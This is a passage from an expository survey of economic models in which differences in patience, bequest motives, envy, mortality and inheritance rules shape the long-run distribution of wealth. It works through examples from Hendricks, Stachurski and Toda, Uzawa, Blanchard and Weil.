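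Hendricks's explanation is based on how precautionary saving lowers the interest rate. Krusell and Smith's households face little risk, so with a single discount factor the interest rate is only just below their discount rate. Making some households slightly more patient therefore pushes their discount rate below the interest rate, and they accumulate wealth for as long as they stay patient. In Hendricks's model everyone saves for retirement and against large shocks, so the interest rate is further below discount rates. A household that becomes slightly more patient holds a somewhat larger buffer but doesn't accumulate without limit. Impatient households also hold more than they would in Krusell and Smith's model, which narrows the distribution further. To check this, Hendricks removed retirement and most of the earnings risk from the version of his model in which parents care about their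 children. The same narrow spread of discount factors then raised the Gini coefficient from 0.38 to 0.61.

For his main estimate, Hendricks inferred how much patience varies from how wealth inequality changes with age. When people start with similar wealth but differ in patience, their wealth diverges as they approach retirement, so larger differences in patience produce more inequality among older people. In his survey data, the Gini coefficient within an age group falls from 0.87 at age 25 to 0.65 at 60, but without differences in patience the model produces too little inequality after middle age. Adding the estimated differences raised the overall Gini coefficient by 0.06 to 0.11 and the richest 1%'s share of wealth by 3 to 13 percentage points. The largest effects appeared only when parents in the model wanted to leave bequests. Without that motive, the richest 1%'s share was still over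 10 percentage points lower than in the data.

Carroll and his co-authors chose a spread of patience that reproduces most of the wealth distribution, so they show that differences in patience are sufficient to do this. Hendricks estimated the spread from separate evidence and then calculated how much inequality it explains. This comes closer to measuring the actual contribution of patience, though it depends on the rest of his life-cycle model being right. His results suggest that differences in patience are an important source of inequality but not the main one, and that under realistic wage risk they are far from producing a single class of owners.

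### The very largest fortunes

At the far top of the distribution, these models fail for a more basic reason. Above some high level, the number of people with more than a given wealth falls roughly as a power of that wealth:

$$P(\text{wealth} > x) \approx A\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Here A is a constant and α is the Pareto exponent. A smaller α means that more of the population is extremely rich. Stachurski and Toda cite an exponent of about 1.5 for wealth and 2 to 3 for income. Each time the threshold doubles, the number of people above it falls by a factor of about 2.8 for wealth and 4 to 8 for income.

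Stachurski and Toda prove that the standard model can't reproduce this difference. If households live forever, hold only a safe asset and have constant discount factors, the Pareto exponent of wealth can't be lower than that of income. If income has an upper bound, so does wealth. By the inequality given earlier, wealth shrinks by a fixed proportion each year before new wages arrive, so a household can become extremely rich only through extremely high wages. Their main theorem assumes that all households are equally patient, but they point out that the result also holds for several types with different fixed discount factors, because the equilibrium interest rate is below every type's discount rate.

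The theorem is about the shape of the extreme tail of the wealth distribution and doesn't limit how much patient households own in total. It still holds if 1% of households are patient and own all the capital because the other 99% face too little risk to hold a buffer. The fortunes of the patient 1% can't be spread more widely at the top than their incomes are. Uninsured risk can therefore leave wealth extremely concentrated among patient households while preventing any one of them from accumulating it without limit.

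A model must let some fortunes keep growing in proportion to their size for a while to produce a heavier tail for wealth than for income. Stachurski and Toda show that dropping any one of their three conditions can achieve this. A model can add random investment returns, make lives finite, or let discount factors change over time, as Krusell and Smith did. *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality*, a later study of how well such models fit the data, also finds that the benchmark versions produce little more dispersion in wealth than in earnings. It adds differences in the assets that households hold to the model.

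## Discount rates that change with wealth, and wealth valued for itself

In the models described so far, an agent's discount rate either stays fixed or changes at random. It may also depend on the agent's wealth. If agents become less patient as they grow richer, the most patient agent's fortune stops growing before that agent owns everything. If they become more patient, small early differences in wealth widen, and the agents who started rich may end up owning the wealth.

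### Impatience that rises with consumption

The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proposed in 1968 that an agent's discount rate depends on its own consumption. In discrete time, its lifetime utility is then

$$U = u(c_0) + \frac{u(c_1)}{1+\rho(c_0)} + \frac{u(c_2)}{(1+\rho(c_0))(1+\rho(c_1))} + \dots$$

where ρ(c) is the discount rate of an agent that consumes c. Extra consumption this year changes the weight on every later year. Economists speak of *increasing marginal impatience* if ρ rises with c, and of *decreasing marginal impatience* if it falls. Epstein and Hynes (1983), in *The Rate of Time Preference and Dynamic Economic Analysis*, applied preferences of this kind to several standard problems, and Lucas and Stokey (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, studied a broader class of them.

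An agent's consumption stays constant when its discount rate at that level of consumption equals the interest rate. Suppose that ρ = a + 0.01c, where a is 1% for one agent and 3% for another, and that the interest rate is 5%. The first agent settles at a consumption of 4 and the second at 2. If both start by consuming 3, the first has a discount rate of 4%, so it saves and its consumption rises. This makes it less patient, and it stops saving once it consumes 4. The second agent starts with a discount rate of 6% and runs down its wealth, but it becomes more patient along the way and keeps what it has left once its consumption reaches 2. (While consumption is changing, an agent's impatience also depends on its expected future utility, but this complication disappears in a steady state.)

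*A Simple Dynamic General Equilibrium Model* (Epstein, 1987) gives a formula for how fast each agent adjusts at a fixed interest rate. If these two agents are as willing to shift consumption between years as agents with logarithmic utility, the first closes half of its remaining gap in about 26 years and the second in about 45.

In a full economy, the interest rate must also adjust until total consumption equals output net of depreciation. Each agent settles at higher consumption when the interest rate is higher, so at 6% the two agents would settle at 5 and 3. But a higher interest rate also means a smaller capital stock and less net output, so only one rate can make consumption equal net output. The steady state is therefore unique and doesn't depend on who was rich at the start. Lucas and Stokey's proof that an economy converges to this steady state covers only two people trading a good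 that nobody can store. Epstein's proof covers any number of agents in an economy with capital, provided the economy starts close enough to the steady state.

Increasing marginal impatience rules out consumption dominance even when agents can borrow and markets are complete, because nobody's consumption goes to zero. It doesn't always rule out capital dominance. An agent's steady wealth is the amount whose interest covers the difference between its consumption and its wage. For example, if the wage is 1, the two agents own 60 and 20 units of capital. If the wage is 3, the first agent owns 20 and the second owes 20.

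The effect must also be strong relative to the gap in patience. In the two-household example without borrowing, the patient household has a discount rate of 6.38% and consumes 1.99, while the impatient one consumes its wage of 1.22. Suppose both discount rates rise with consumption at the same speed, and that at equal consumption the impatient household's rate is 3.5 percentage points higher. The impatient household will hold capital only if consuming 0.77 less than the patient one lowers its discount rate by at least 3.5 points, so discount rates must rise by at least 4.5 points per unit of consumption. If a household doubled its consumption from 1.22 to 2.44, its discount rate would have to rise by 5.6 points.

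### The case for the assumption, and the evidence against it

Economists adopted increasing marginal impatience largely because their models were unstable without it. Epstein observes that stability appears to be the only justification Uzawa, Lucas and Stokey offered, and adds two arguments of his own.

One argument for increasing marginal impatience is that an agent that expects a better future has less need to provide for it, and so should give more weight to the present. The other argument concerns risk. Suppose a coin toss gives an agent either high consumption in two different years or low consumption in both. Many people would rather toss the coin to decide which year is high and which is low, so that they avoid having two bad years. Epstein had shown in earlier work that, for the discrete-time version of these preferences, this aversion is equivalent to increasing marginal impatience.

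Obstfeld (1989), in *Intertemporal Dependence, Impatience, and Dynamics*, offers a related defence of increasing marginal impatience. Under this assumption, consuming more in one period makes extra consumption in later periods less valuable, much as a large lunch makes dinner less valuable. The effect is strongest for periods close together. The opposite holds for habit-forming goods, but Obstfeld thinks it unlikely to hold for consumption in general.

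Many economists found these defences unconvincing. Obstfeld reports that Tjalling Koopmans guessed most economists would, on introspection, expect impatience to fall as consumption rises. He also cites a 1989 textbook in which Olivier Blanchard and Stanley Fischer warned students that Uzawa's preferences were "not recommended for general use". Andolfatto and Redekop object that people who have built up wealth don't seem to accumulate less as they grow richer.

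Sustained economic growth creates another difficulty. If everyone's consumption doubles, the agent that was content at 4 now consumes 8, and its discount rate has risen from 5% to 9%. Further growth would keep raising its discount rate, and the interest rate would have to rise too. In *Recursive Preferences and Balanced Growth*, Farmer and Lahiri prove more generally that, with the kind of utility that normally allows steady growth, either steady growth is impossible or all agents have the same constant discount factor. They avoid this result only by letting preferences change over time.

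The data also suggest the opposite, that people with higher incomes are more patient. Lawrance (1991), in *Poverty and the Rate of Time Preference*, estimated discount rates in the United States from changes in households' consumption over time. Rates were three to five percentage points higher for households with low long-run incomes than for those with high ones, and controlling for race and education widened the difference. White, college-educated families among the top 5% of earners had a rate of 12%, while the highest rate for any group was 19%. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues later surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that income and patience are positively correlated both within and across countries.

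This correlation between wealth and patience is hard to reconcile with an economy near the steady state of Epstein's model, where everyone's discount rate equals the interest rate, so the rich and poor are equally impatient. The correlation doesn't prove that becoming richer makes people more patient, because patient people also save more and so become richer.

Some evidence suggests that income itself affects patience. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* reports that losing income makes people discount the future more, and suggests that poverty may partly perpetuate itself in this way. Dean and Sautmann (2014) urge caution about experiments in which people choose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. Someone who has just lost income and can't borrow will take the early payment even if their underlying patience hasn't changed, and data from Mali show effects of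 this kind. Lawrance's method is less vulnerable to this problem. A household that can't borrow consumes less this year, relative to next year, than it would like, which makes it look *more* patient than it is. Borrowing limits would therefore tend to hide the pattern she found.

### When wealth makes agents more patient

Under decreasing marginal impatience, an agent that starts above or below the level of consumption at which its discount rate equals the interest rate moves further away from it. Suppose that ρ = a − 0.01c over some range, with a equal to 9% for one agent and 7% for another, and an interest rate of 5%. Their discount rates again equal the interest rate at consumption levels of 4 and 2. An agent that consumes more than its level has a discount rate below 5%, so it saves, grows richer and becomes more patient still. An agent that consumes less runs down its wealth and becomes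 more impatient.

The agent with *a* = 7% is naturally more patient, since its discount rate is lower at any given level of consumption. But if it starts poor and consumes only 1, its discount rate is 6%, and it spends down its wealth. If the other agent starts rich and consumes 5, its discount rate is 4%, and it saves. A naturally patient agent needs less wealth to start saving, but a less patient one also saves if it inherits enough.

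As the growing agents accumulate capital, they push the interest rate down, which raises the consumption an agent needs to avoid shrinking. At an interest rate of 4%, the two agents need to consume 5 and 3 to stay level, so some agents that were growing start to shrink. Epstein proves that a steady state in which every agent consumes can be stable only if at most one agent has decreasing impatience. With two or more such agents, the economy moves away from that steady state.

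In Uzawa's formula, impatience depends on current consumption, so one extravagant year changes an agent's impatience at once and for that year only. Hayashi finds this an odd explanation of why the rich are patient. Later models make patience depend on something more lasting. Ingmar Schumacher and Holger Strulik let the discount rate fall as an agent's capital rises, and found several steady states, the lowest of which is a poverty trap. Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan proposed in 1997 that people spend resources to become more patient. In their model, a person does this once, at the start of life.

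Hayashi lets households invest in patience throughout their lives. Each household has a stock of "patience capital", π, and the higher it is, the lower the household's discount rate. The stock wears out at a rate δ, and the household can rebuild it by spending an amount z each year:

$$\dot{\pi} = -\delta\pi + g(z)$$

where g is the patience that this spending produces. Education is Hayashi's main example, and he cites experiments in which it made people more patient. Utility in the model is always positive, so a patient household puts more weight on something good, and this gives it a reason to pay for patience.

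At a fixed interest rate, each household has a steady state in which its discount rate equals the interest rate, but it reaches that state only if its initial wealth and patience lie exactly on a certain curve. A household above the curve invests in patience, saves more, and grows richer without limit. A household below it stops investing in patience, gradually loses the patience it has, and eventually sees its consumption go to zero. The curve slopes downward, so a poor household needs more patience than a rich one to be above it. Two households with identical preferences can end up at opposite extremes because one started with more wealth.

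Hayashi shows that the instability persists if returns to capital diminish slightly and there are at least three households. If returns diminish more strongly, the lower interest rate makes it harder to stay above the curve, but it also makes patience a more attractive investment than physical capital. He doesn't settle which effect is stronger. A government can transfer machines and money between households but not patience, so in this model the same inequality may return after redistribution.

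### Envy and the initially rich

In the models above, wealth changes an agent's preferences. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2024), in *Present-Biased Envy, Inequality, and Growth*, get a similar result from agents with identical, unchanging preferences and the same discount factor β, who differ only in their initial capital. Each agent compares its consumption this year with the average, but expects to stop making such comparisons next year. It chooses its plan to maximise

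$$\ln(c_t - \gamma\bar{c}_t) + \beta\ln c_{t+1} + \beta^2 \ln c_{t+2} + \dots$$

where c̄ is average consumption and γ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of envy. When next year comes the agent is envious again, so it revises its plan. It never learns to expect this.

Let W be an agent's wealth, including the present value of its future wages. The agent saves β(W − γc̄), which is a smaller share of W for a poor agent than for a rich one, because both try to keep up with the same average. As long as everyone can afford this, the difference between an agent's wealth and the average, as a fraction of the average, is multiplied each period by

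$$\frac{1-\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This number is above 1 whenever there is any envy. For example, with β = 0.95 and γ = 0.3 it is about 1.021, so relative differences in wealth double every 33 years. If half the agents start 1% above the average and half 1% below, the poorer half are ruined after about 216 years. Once an agent's wealth, which includes its future wages, falls below γc̄, the agent spends all of it at once, and all its later wages go to its creditors.

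After a finite time, only the agents who were richest at the start own or consume anything. Someone who started second richest may gain ground for a while but eventually loses everything too. This is Bewley's consumption dominance, except that initial wealth, rather than patience, determines who wins. Envy also makes the winners save less. In the example, the richer half end up behaving like agents with a β of 0.942, so the long-run interest rate is 6.2% instead of 5.3%, and the capital stock is smaller.

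This result requires that agents keep failing to foresee their own envy and that they can borrow against all their future wages. If agents expect to be envious in every period, envy can still raise inequality, but it doesn't concentrate all wealth among the initially richest. Borissov and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that if borrowing is impossible and envy is strong enough, the initially richest will still own all the capital while everyone else lives on wages.

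### A taste for wealth itself

An agent may also value wealth for more than the consumption it pays for, perhaps because it brings status or because the agent enjoys accumulating it. Suen adds this motive to Becker's economy. Utility now depends on both consumption c and the agent's capital k, and in a steady state without growth, an agent that owns capital satisfies

$$\rho - r = \frac{u_k}{u_c}$$

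where u_k and u_c are the marginal utilities of capital and consumption. The left side is what the agent loses by holding a unit of capital that earns less than its own discount rate. The right side is the pleasure of owning that unit, measured in consumption. If u_k is zero, only an agent whose ρ equals r can hold capital, as in Becker's model. If u_k is positive, agents with different discount rates can all hold some.

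Suppose utility is ln c + θ ln k, where θ is the strength of the taste for wealth. The right side is then θc/k, which grows without limit as k goes to zero, so nobody lets their capital run out, however impatient they are. If the first unit of wealth brought only limited pleasure, a sufficiently impatient agent would still hold none. The next table applies the logarithmic form to the two-household example.

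| Strength of taste (θ) | Interest rate | Total capital | Patient household's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Becker) | 6.4% | 12.1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 6.2% | 12.4 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 13.6 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 18.8 | 73% |

A stronger taste for wealth reduces inequality because it makes both households save more, which pushes the interest rate further below both discount rates. Each household's capital depends on the gap between its discount rate and the interest rate. This gap is 22 times as large for the impatient household as for the patient one when θ is 0.01, but only about twice as large when θ is 0.2.

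Suen calibrated the model to the United States with 1,000 agents whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0.966 and 0.992. He took this range from Lawrance's study, which also reports lower estimates than the 12% to 19% discount rates quoted above. All agents earn the same wage.

| Strength of taste (θ) | Gini coefficient of wealth | Share of richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.92 | 81% |
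| 0.012 | 0.80 | 54% |
| 0.0177 | 0.71 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1% |
| United States | 0.80 | 35% |

A θ of 0.012 reproduces the Gini coefficient of wealth but gives the richest 1% far too much, while raising θ to 0.0177 gets their share about right but makes the overall distribution too equal. Income is also far too equal in both versions, because everyone earns the same wage. Suen therefore let agents invest in their own skills, and the patient ones invest more. This brings the Gini coefficient of income to 0.57, close to the actual 0.55, but the richest 1% then own only 19% of wealth.

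Suen has no independent measurement of θ and chooses it to fit the wealth distribution, so the calibration shows only that a taste for wealth could explain the data. The values that fit are small, and at these values everyone owns something, but the poorest 40% own only 5% to 7% of all wealth. Suen notes that Yulei Luo and Eric Young also found that a taste for wealth reduces inequality, in a model where people are equally patient and differ only in their luck with wages.

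These results assume that everyone has the same taste for wealth. If only the patient household has it, with a θ of 0.05, the interest rate falls to 5.6%. That is far below the impatient household's discount rate of 9.9%, and that household has no other reason to hold capital. The patient household therefore owns everything, as in Becker's economy, but the total is 11% larger. The impatient household gains only through its wage, which rises by about 4%.

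If only the *impatient* household has the taste for wealth, its share of the capital grows with θ, from 16% at a θ of 0.05 to all of it at about 0.21. When the gap in patience is smaller, a weaker taste is enough. If the impatient household's discount rate were only 0.1 percentage points higher than the patient one's, it would own all the capital at a θ of 0.006, which is below the values Suen needed to match the United States.

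## Death, new arrivals and the motive to leave bequests

Most of the agents discussed so far live forever, but real savers die. Whether a patient person's fortune keeps growing after death depends on who owns it next.

### Saving for a single lifetime

Suppose people work for 30 years, spend 30 years in retirement and leave nothing behind. Economists call a model of such an economy an *overlapping generations* model, because young workers and retired people are alive at the same time. Maurice Allais and Paul Samuelson independently proposed the first such models, in 1947 and 1958, according to HET Website's *Overlapping Generations*.

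A worker earns w over a working life, saves s of it, and lives on the savings and their return in retirement. With logarithmic utility, the worker maximises ln(w − s) + β³⁰ ln((1 + R)s), where R is the return over 30 years. The best choice is

$$s = \frac{\beta^{30}}{1+\beta^{30}}\,w$$

The share of the wage that a worker saves does not depend on the return on capital. A worker with a β of 0.94 saves 13.5% of the wage, and one with a β of 0.91 saves 5.6%. If half the workers are of each type, the patient half own 71% of the capital. Each new generation starts with a wage and no capital, so differences in saving accumulate over only one lifetime and the patient half's share stays at 71%.

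### A constant risk of death

In this example, the impatient own capital mainly to pay for consumption in old age. Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model leaves out retirement and so isolates the effect of death. Every adult in the model has the same chance of dying each year, regardless of age, as Johns Hopkins University's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* explains.

Let d be the fraction of adults who die each year. An equal number of new adults start work, with a wage but no capital. People who don't care about heirs gain nothing from wealth they leave at death, so they promise it to an insurer in return for a higher yield while they live. An insurer that breaks even can pay survivors (1 + r)/(1 − d) for each unit they saved. But savers also know that they may not be alive next year, so they multiply next year's utility by β(1 − d) instead of β. The two effects cancel:

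$$\beta(1-d)\times\frac{1+r}{1-d} = \beta(1+r)$$

With logarithmic utility, a survivor's wealth, including future wages, therefore grows by the factor β(1 + r) each year, exactly as an immortal agent's would. The difference is that the fortune ends with its owner. Only a fraction 1 − d of a type's members survive the year, so the wealth of its existing members as a group grows by the factor (1 − d)β(1 + r). New adults meanwhile bring in the same amount of fresh wealth each year. The type's total stays finite if this factor is below 1, and in Blanchard's continuous-time version the condition is simply

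$$r < \rho + d$$

When r is between ρ and ρ + d, the average member of the type owns

$$k = \frac{w\,(r-\rho)}{(r+d)(\rho+d-r)}$$

This is zero when r equals ρ and goes to infinity as r approaches ρ + d. In Becker's economy, the interest rate had to fall to the most patient household's discount rate. Here it settles somewhat above that rate, so households with discount rates between the two also save.

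The gap is narrow because it is always smaller than d. In the two-household example, with 2% of adults dying each year and no borrowing, the interest rate is 7.4%. The impatient type, whose discount rate is 9.9%, still owns nothing. It would own capital only if more than 5.7% of adults died each year, which means an average adult life of about 17 years or less. The table shows smaller differences in patience, again with 2% of adults dying each year, and with a β of 0.96 for the patient half of the population.

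| Discount factor of the less patient half | Their discount rate | Interest rate | Patient half's share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 100% |
| 0.952 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 97% |
| 0.955 | 4.7% | 5.0% | 81% |
| 0.958 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 0.959 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 56% |

So at realistic death rates, death alone spreads capital only among people who are almost equally patient. Death does much more to prevent consumption dominance. Suppose the households in the two-household example can borrow against all their future wages, with life insurance to cover the debt. Each impatient adult's consumption falls with age, but nobody can borrow against the wages of people who have yet to start work. With 2% of adults dying each year, the average impatient adult consumes about 60% of a wage, and this average never falls.

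Death also affects how the largest fortunes are distributed. In the table's top row, a patient person's wealth grows by 0.9% a year and doubles in 77 years, and about a fifth of people live that long after starting work. Doubling a wealth threshold therefore cuts the number of people above it to about a fifth, which gives a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 2.25. Stachurski and Toda prove that in a simplified version of the models that Carroll and others solved numerically, a stationary equilibrium always exists, and wealth has a Pareto tail if and only if discount factors differ. In their economy one agent's saving is another's debt, so if everyone were equally patient, the interest rate would equal the common discount rate and nobody's wealth would grow.

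### Why people leave bequests

A parent who cares about a child's happiness as well as its own has lifetime utility

$$V_t = u(c_t) + \beta V_{t+1}$$

where V at t + 1 is the child's lifetime utility. The child's utility includes the grandchild's in the same way, so substituting repeatedly gives u(c) for this generation, plus β times u(c) for the next, plus β² times u(c) for the one after, without end. This is the utility function of an immortal agent. Michel, Thibault and Vidal (2006), in *Intergenerational altruism and neoclassical growth models*, trace the approach to the economist Robert Barro and describe how a chain of private transfers ties all generations of such a family together.

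The chain holds only while bequests are positive. Parents usually can't leave their children debts, which is the borrowing limit in Becker's economy applied between generations. With full concern for heirs, capital dominance therefore returns even though everyone dies, because the families that care most about their descendants end up with all the capital. In less caring families, each generation lives on its own wage.

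Bernheim and Bagwell object to treating families as separate dynasties. Children have two parents, usually from different families, so each person belongs to many dynasties and the links spread through the whole population. If these links all worked as Barro's model assumes, no public redistribution, distorting tax or price would have any effect. Since this is plainly false, they conclude that the world "is not even approximately dynastic". By this argument, the model describes families in general poorly, though some families may still behave like dynasties.

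Parents may instead enjoy the act of giving, without regard to what the heir needs. Michel and colleagues call such motives "ad hoc altruism". In a simple version, each parent leaves a fixed fraction x of everything it has. Suppose invested wealth grows fourfold in a generation, or about 4.7% a year. A parent who inherited b and earned w then has w + 4b, so the family's bequest settles where b = x(w + 4b), or

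$$b = \frac{x\,w}{1-4x}$$

A family that gives away 20% leaves a bequest equal to a lifetime's wages, and one that gives away 10% leaves a sixth of that. The more generous family is six times as rich, but it doesn't come to own all the wealth, because the other keeps making bequests out of its wages. The bequests of a family that gave away 25% would grow without limit, so if such families existed, their saving would push the return down until the growth stopped.

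Many bequests are accidental, because people save for their old age and die before spending the money. Suppose Blanchard's insurers don't exist, and each person's savings pass to one heir, who is equally patient and starts work at that moment. If nobody cares about their heirs, everyone discounts the next year by β(1 − d). The heir has the same assets, wage and preferences as the person who died, and so continues the same plan. The family behaves exactly like an immortal household with a discount factor of β(1 − d), and the most patient families end up owning everything, even though none of their members intended to leave a bequest. In the two-household example with 2% dying each year, the interest rate settles at 8.6% and total capital at 9.2 instead of 12.1.

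The results for caring parents and for accidental bequests hold only if heirs are as patient as the people they inherit from and the fortune stays in one piece. The next section covers division among several heirs. Andolfatto and Redekop drop the patience condition in their model, where a fraction of agents die each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose discount factors are drawn at random, independently of the parent's. Patient agents are richer on average, but an agent's initial wealth depends on what they inherited. As in Krusell and Smith's model, changes in patience between generations keep any family from gaining a lasting advantage.

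Real families are probably somewhere in between. Hendricks found that differences in patience add more to inequality when children are about as patient as their parents. Parents may also be able to choose how much to leave each child. *Heterogeneous dynasties and the political economy of public debt* assumes that a fixed proportion of every parent's children are selfish, and that altruistic parents can tell which ones and adjust their bequests accordingly. A parent who also cares about grandchildren has a reason to leave more to a child who will pass some of it on, which would keep part of the fortune from spendthrift heirs.

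### Altruistic and selfish families together

Philippe Michel and Pierre Pestieau published a growth model in 1998 in which only some families are altruistic. The retirement example at the start of this section can show how such a mixture works. With the same production function and yearly depreciation as before, the interest rate settles at about 6.2% a year if all workers are selfish, half with a β of 0.94 and half with 0.91. We can then add a few altruistic families, too few for their labor to matter, in which parents weigh a child's lifetime utility at γ times their own.

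In a steady state, a parent who leaves a bequest must be indifferent to leaving slightly more, which requires γ(1 + R) = 1. At an interest rate of 6.2% a year, money grows about sixfold over 30 years, so a parent whose γ is below about 0.16 leaves nothing, as a selfish parent would, despite caring about the child. If γ is 0.31, equivalent to a discount rate of 4% a year, the altruistic families accumulate capital until the interest rate falls to 4%, and they then own 49% of the capital. If γ is 0.55, equivalent to 2% a year, they own 73%.

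The altruistic families own all inherited wealth in both cases, but the selfish families still own their retirement savings. The altruists would own everything only if the selfish families didn't save for retirement either. N. Gregory Mankiw's 2000 "savers–spenders" model is close to this extreme, since its spenders consume whatever they earn.

In *Heterogeneous Bequests and Social Inequalities*, Borissov, Bosi and colleagues (2025) study two types of families, one more altruistic than the other. They prove that every path of consumption, bequests and capital converges to a single steady state, so their model has none of the lasting cycles that can occur in Becker's discrete-time economy.

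### Newcomers without capital

In Blanchard's model, some agents die and new ones arrive every year. Weil (1989), in *Overlapping Families of Infinitely-Lived Agents*, showed that the arrivals matter more than the deaths. Families in Weil's economy last forever, but new ones keep entering, and existing families leave them nothing. This economy still has most of the properties of an overlapping generations model. For example, it can be inefficient or have asset bubbles, and government borrowing generally affects saving.

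Whether population growth has this effect depends on whether the new people belong to existing families. *The Basic Representative Agent Model* (Groth, 2015) explains that births in the standard growth model only enlarge existing families, so they add no agents with separate interests. In Weil's model, the newcomers have no economic ties to existing families, as might be true of immigrants without assets or children whose parents leave them nothing.

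Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add differences in patience. In their model, new agents who live forever keep entering with no capital, and existing agents don't take the newcomers' welfare into account. They assume that capital and labour are substitutes in production and that utility is isoelastic, which means that a 1% rise in consumption always lowers marginal utility by the same percentage. They prove that the model then has exactly one stationary equilibrium, in which capital per person is constant. In this equilibrium, either the most patient agents own all the capital or some less patient agents own part of it too.

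If only the most patient agents saved, there would be an interest rate at which they supplied all the capital that firms use. Under the saving rule, the next most patient group also saves if that rate is above its discount rate. Otherwise, the most patient own everything.

If the population grows at a rate n, a type's wealth per person stays finite only if r is below about ρ + n. Newcomers therefore limit how far the interest rate can exceed the lowest discount rate, as deaths do in Blanchard's model. Suppose half the agents have a discount factor β of 0.96 and half 0.95, with the production function used throughout and no borrowing. If the population grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 4.9%. The less patient half own nothing, because their discount rate of 5.3% is above the interest rate. They begin to own capital once population growth exceeds 2.9% a year. With discount factors of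 0.94 and 0.91, growth would have to exceed 7.7%.

Bouché and Pakhnin also show that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first kind of equilibrium to the second. Each policy raises savers' return. Public debt adds assets that savers will hold only at a higher interest rate. A labour tax leaves the most patient newcomers with less to save, so capital becomes scarcer. A subsidy adds directly to the return on capital.

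These policies may have to be large. In the example with discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95 and 2% growth, the less patient half start to own capital when public debt exceeds about 2.4 times annual output, if a tax on wages pays the interest that new borrowing doesn't cover. Without debt, a labour tax of about 48% would also lead them to own capital, if the government spent the revenue on services that don't affect saving. Wider ownership is also a poor measure of welfare here, because owning a little capital does little to compensate an impatient worker for losing about half their wage to tax.

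### An immortal foundation among mortal savers

A charitable foundation doesn't die and needs no heirs. Suppose one exists in Blanchard's economy, where everyone else has a discount factor β of 0.96 and a 2% chance of dying each year. Without the foundation, the interest rate would be 4.8%. The foundation spends a fixed fraction of its endowment each year and invests the rest. An agent with logarithmic utility and no wages would spend a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each year, so a foundation that spends 4% is as patient as everyone else.

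| Share of endowment spent each year | Long-run interest rate | Foundation's share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 4.5% | 4.7% | 11% |
| 4.3% | 4.5% | 53% |
| 4.1% | 4.3% | 86% |
| 4.0% | 4.2% | 100% |

A foundation that spends 4.3% is less patient than every person in this economy, yet it ends up with more than half the capital because it never dies and never has to start accumulating again. People own something in the middle rows because the interest rate there is above their discount rate of 4.2%. If they also had to save for retirement, they would own something in every row, as the selfish families did alongside the altruistic ones, but in both cases they need wages to save from.

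The process can be extremely slow. At the initial interest rate, a foundation that spends 4.3% of its endowment a year doubles it only about every 270 years. One that spends 3% doubles it in 43 years, but still needs nearly three centuries to go from 0.1% of all capital to 10%. The spending rule also matters more than immortality. If the foundation's charter required it to spend 5% a year, its endowment would halve about every 145 years.

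## How inheritance rules and family size divide fortunes

Unlike the foundation in the previous section, which keeps its endowment whole, a family that divides its fortune among several heirs has to rebuild it in every generation. The division can reduce each heir's wealth by more than a patient parent's saving adds.

### The dilution rate

If n heirs receive equal shares every T years, wealth per heir falls, averaged over time, at a yearly rate of

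$$\frac{\ln n}{T}$$

If a fortune is divided equally among three heirs every 30 years, it must grow by 3.7% a year for each heir to inherit as much as the parent started with. At an interest rate of 5%, an owner with logarithmic utility and a discount factor (β) of 0.96 increases the fortune by only 0.8% a year, or 27% over 30 years. Each heir then receives 42% of what the parent started with. The interest rate would have to be 8.1% for the fortune to grow fast enough to offset the division.

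Unequal division slows the decline for the favoured heir. The wealth of an heir who receives a fraction a of the estate falls at the rate −ln(a)/T a year. This rate is zero under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits everything. Marriage also slows the decline. If each heir marries someone with an equal inheritance, the couple owns two shares, so wealth per couple falls at only ln(n/2)/T a year. The next table assumes a β of 0.96 and 30 years between generations.

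| Children and division | Yearly dilution | Interest rate that keeps wealth level |
|---|---|---|
| One child, or primogeniture | 0 | 4.2% |
| Two, equal shares | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Three, equal shares | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| Three, one of whom gets half (favoured heir) | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Three, equal shares, all marry equally rich heirs | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Two, equal shares, both marry equally rich heirs | 0 | 4.2% |

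Rich families with two children who marry into other rich families therefore lose nothing to division.

### Wealth per person and wealth per lineage

Dividing an estate among heirs reduces each descendant's wealth but not the lineage's total. If every family has three children and marries within its own type, patient families need an interest rate of 5.6% to keep their wealth per couple constant. A family with a discount factor (β) of 0.95 would need 6.7%, so at 5.6% it runs down its capital. Dividing estates therefore raises the interest rate without giving less patient families any of the capital.

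The result changes if patient families have more children. Suppose couples with a β of 0.96 have three children and couples with a β of 0.95 have two, and ignore wages. Relative to the other lineage, the patient lineage's total wealth grows by about 1.05% a year, but its wealth per couple falls by 0.3% a year. The patient lineage eventually owns nearly everything, but its average member becomes poorer than the other lineage's.

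In *Patience Breeds Interest*, Stefanski and Trew (2019) build a model in which parents choose how many children to have and divide their capital equally among them. More patient parents choose more children, who inherit their patience. After the first period, the ratio of one lineage's consumption to another's grows at the same rate as the ratio of their populations. The most patient lineage ends up with nearly all the consumption and nearly all the people, but its consumption per household never rises relative to that of other lineages. Stefanski and Trew also find in German survey data that people who call themselves patient have more children, after controlling for income and age.

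These calculations, apart from Stefanski and Trew's, assume that having more children doesn't lead parents to save more. If parents instead add up their children's utilities, counting each in full, they save enough extra to offset the division. The saving rule then applies to consumption per person, and the interest rate returns to 4.2% however many heirs there are.

A lineage's total wealth matters most while its members act together. After five generations with three children each, a founder has 243 descendants in the youngest generation. A fortune kept in one trust or company, whose managers decide how much to reinvest, can keep growing like that of a single patient owner. But if each descendant can sell a share, the fortune has 243 owners with different spouses, temperaments and plans.

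### What the classic models conclude

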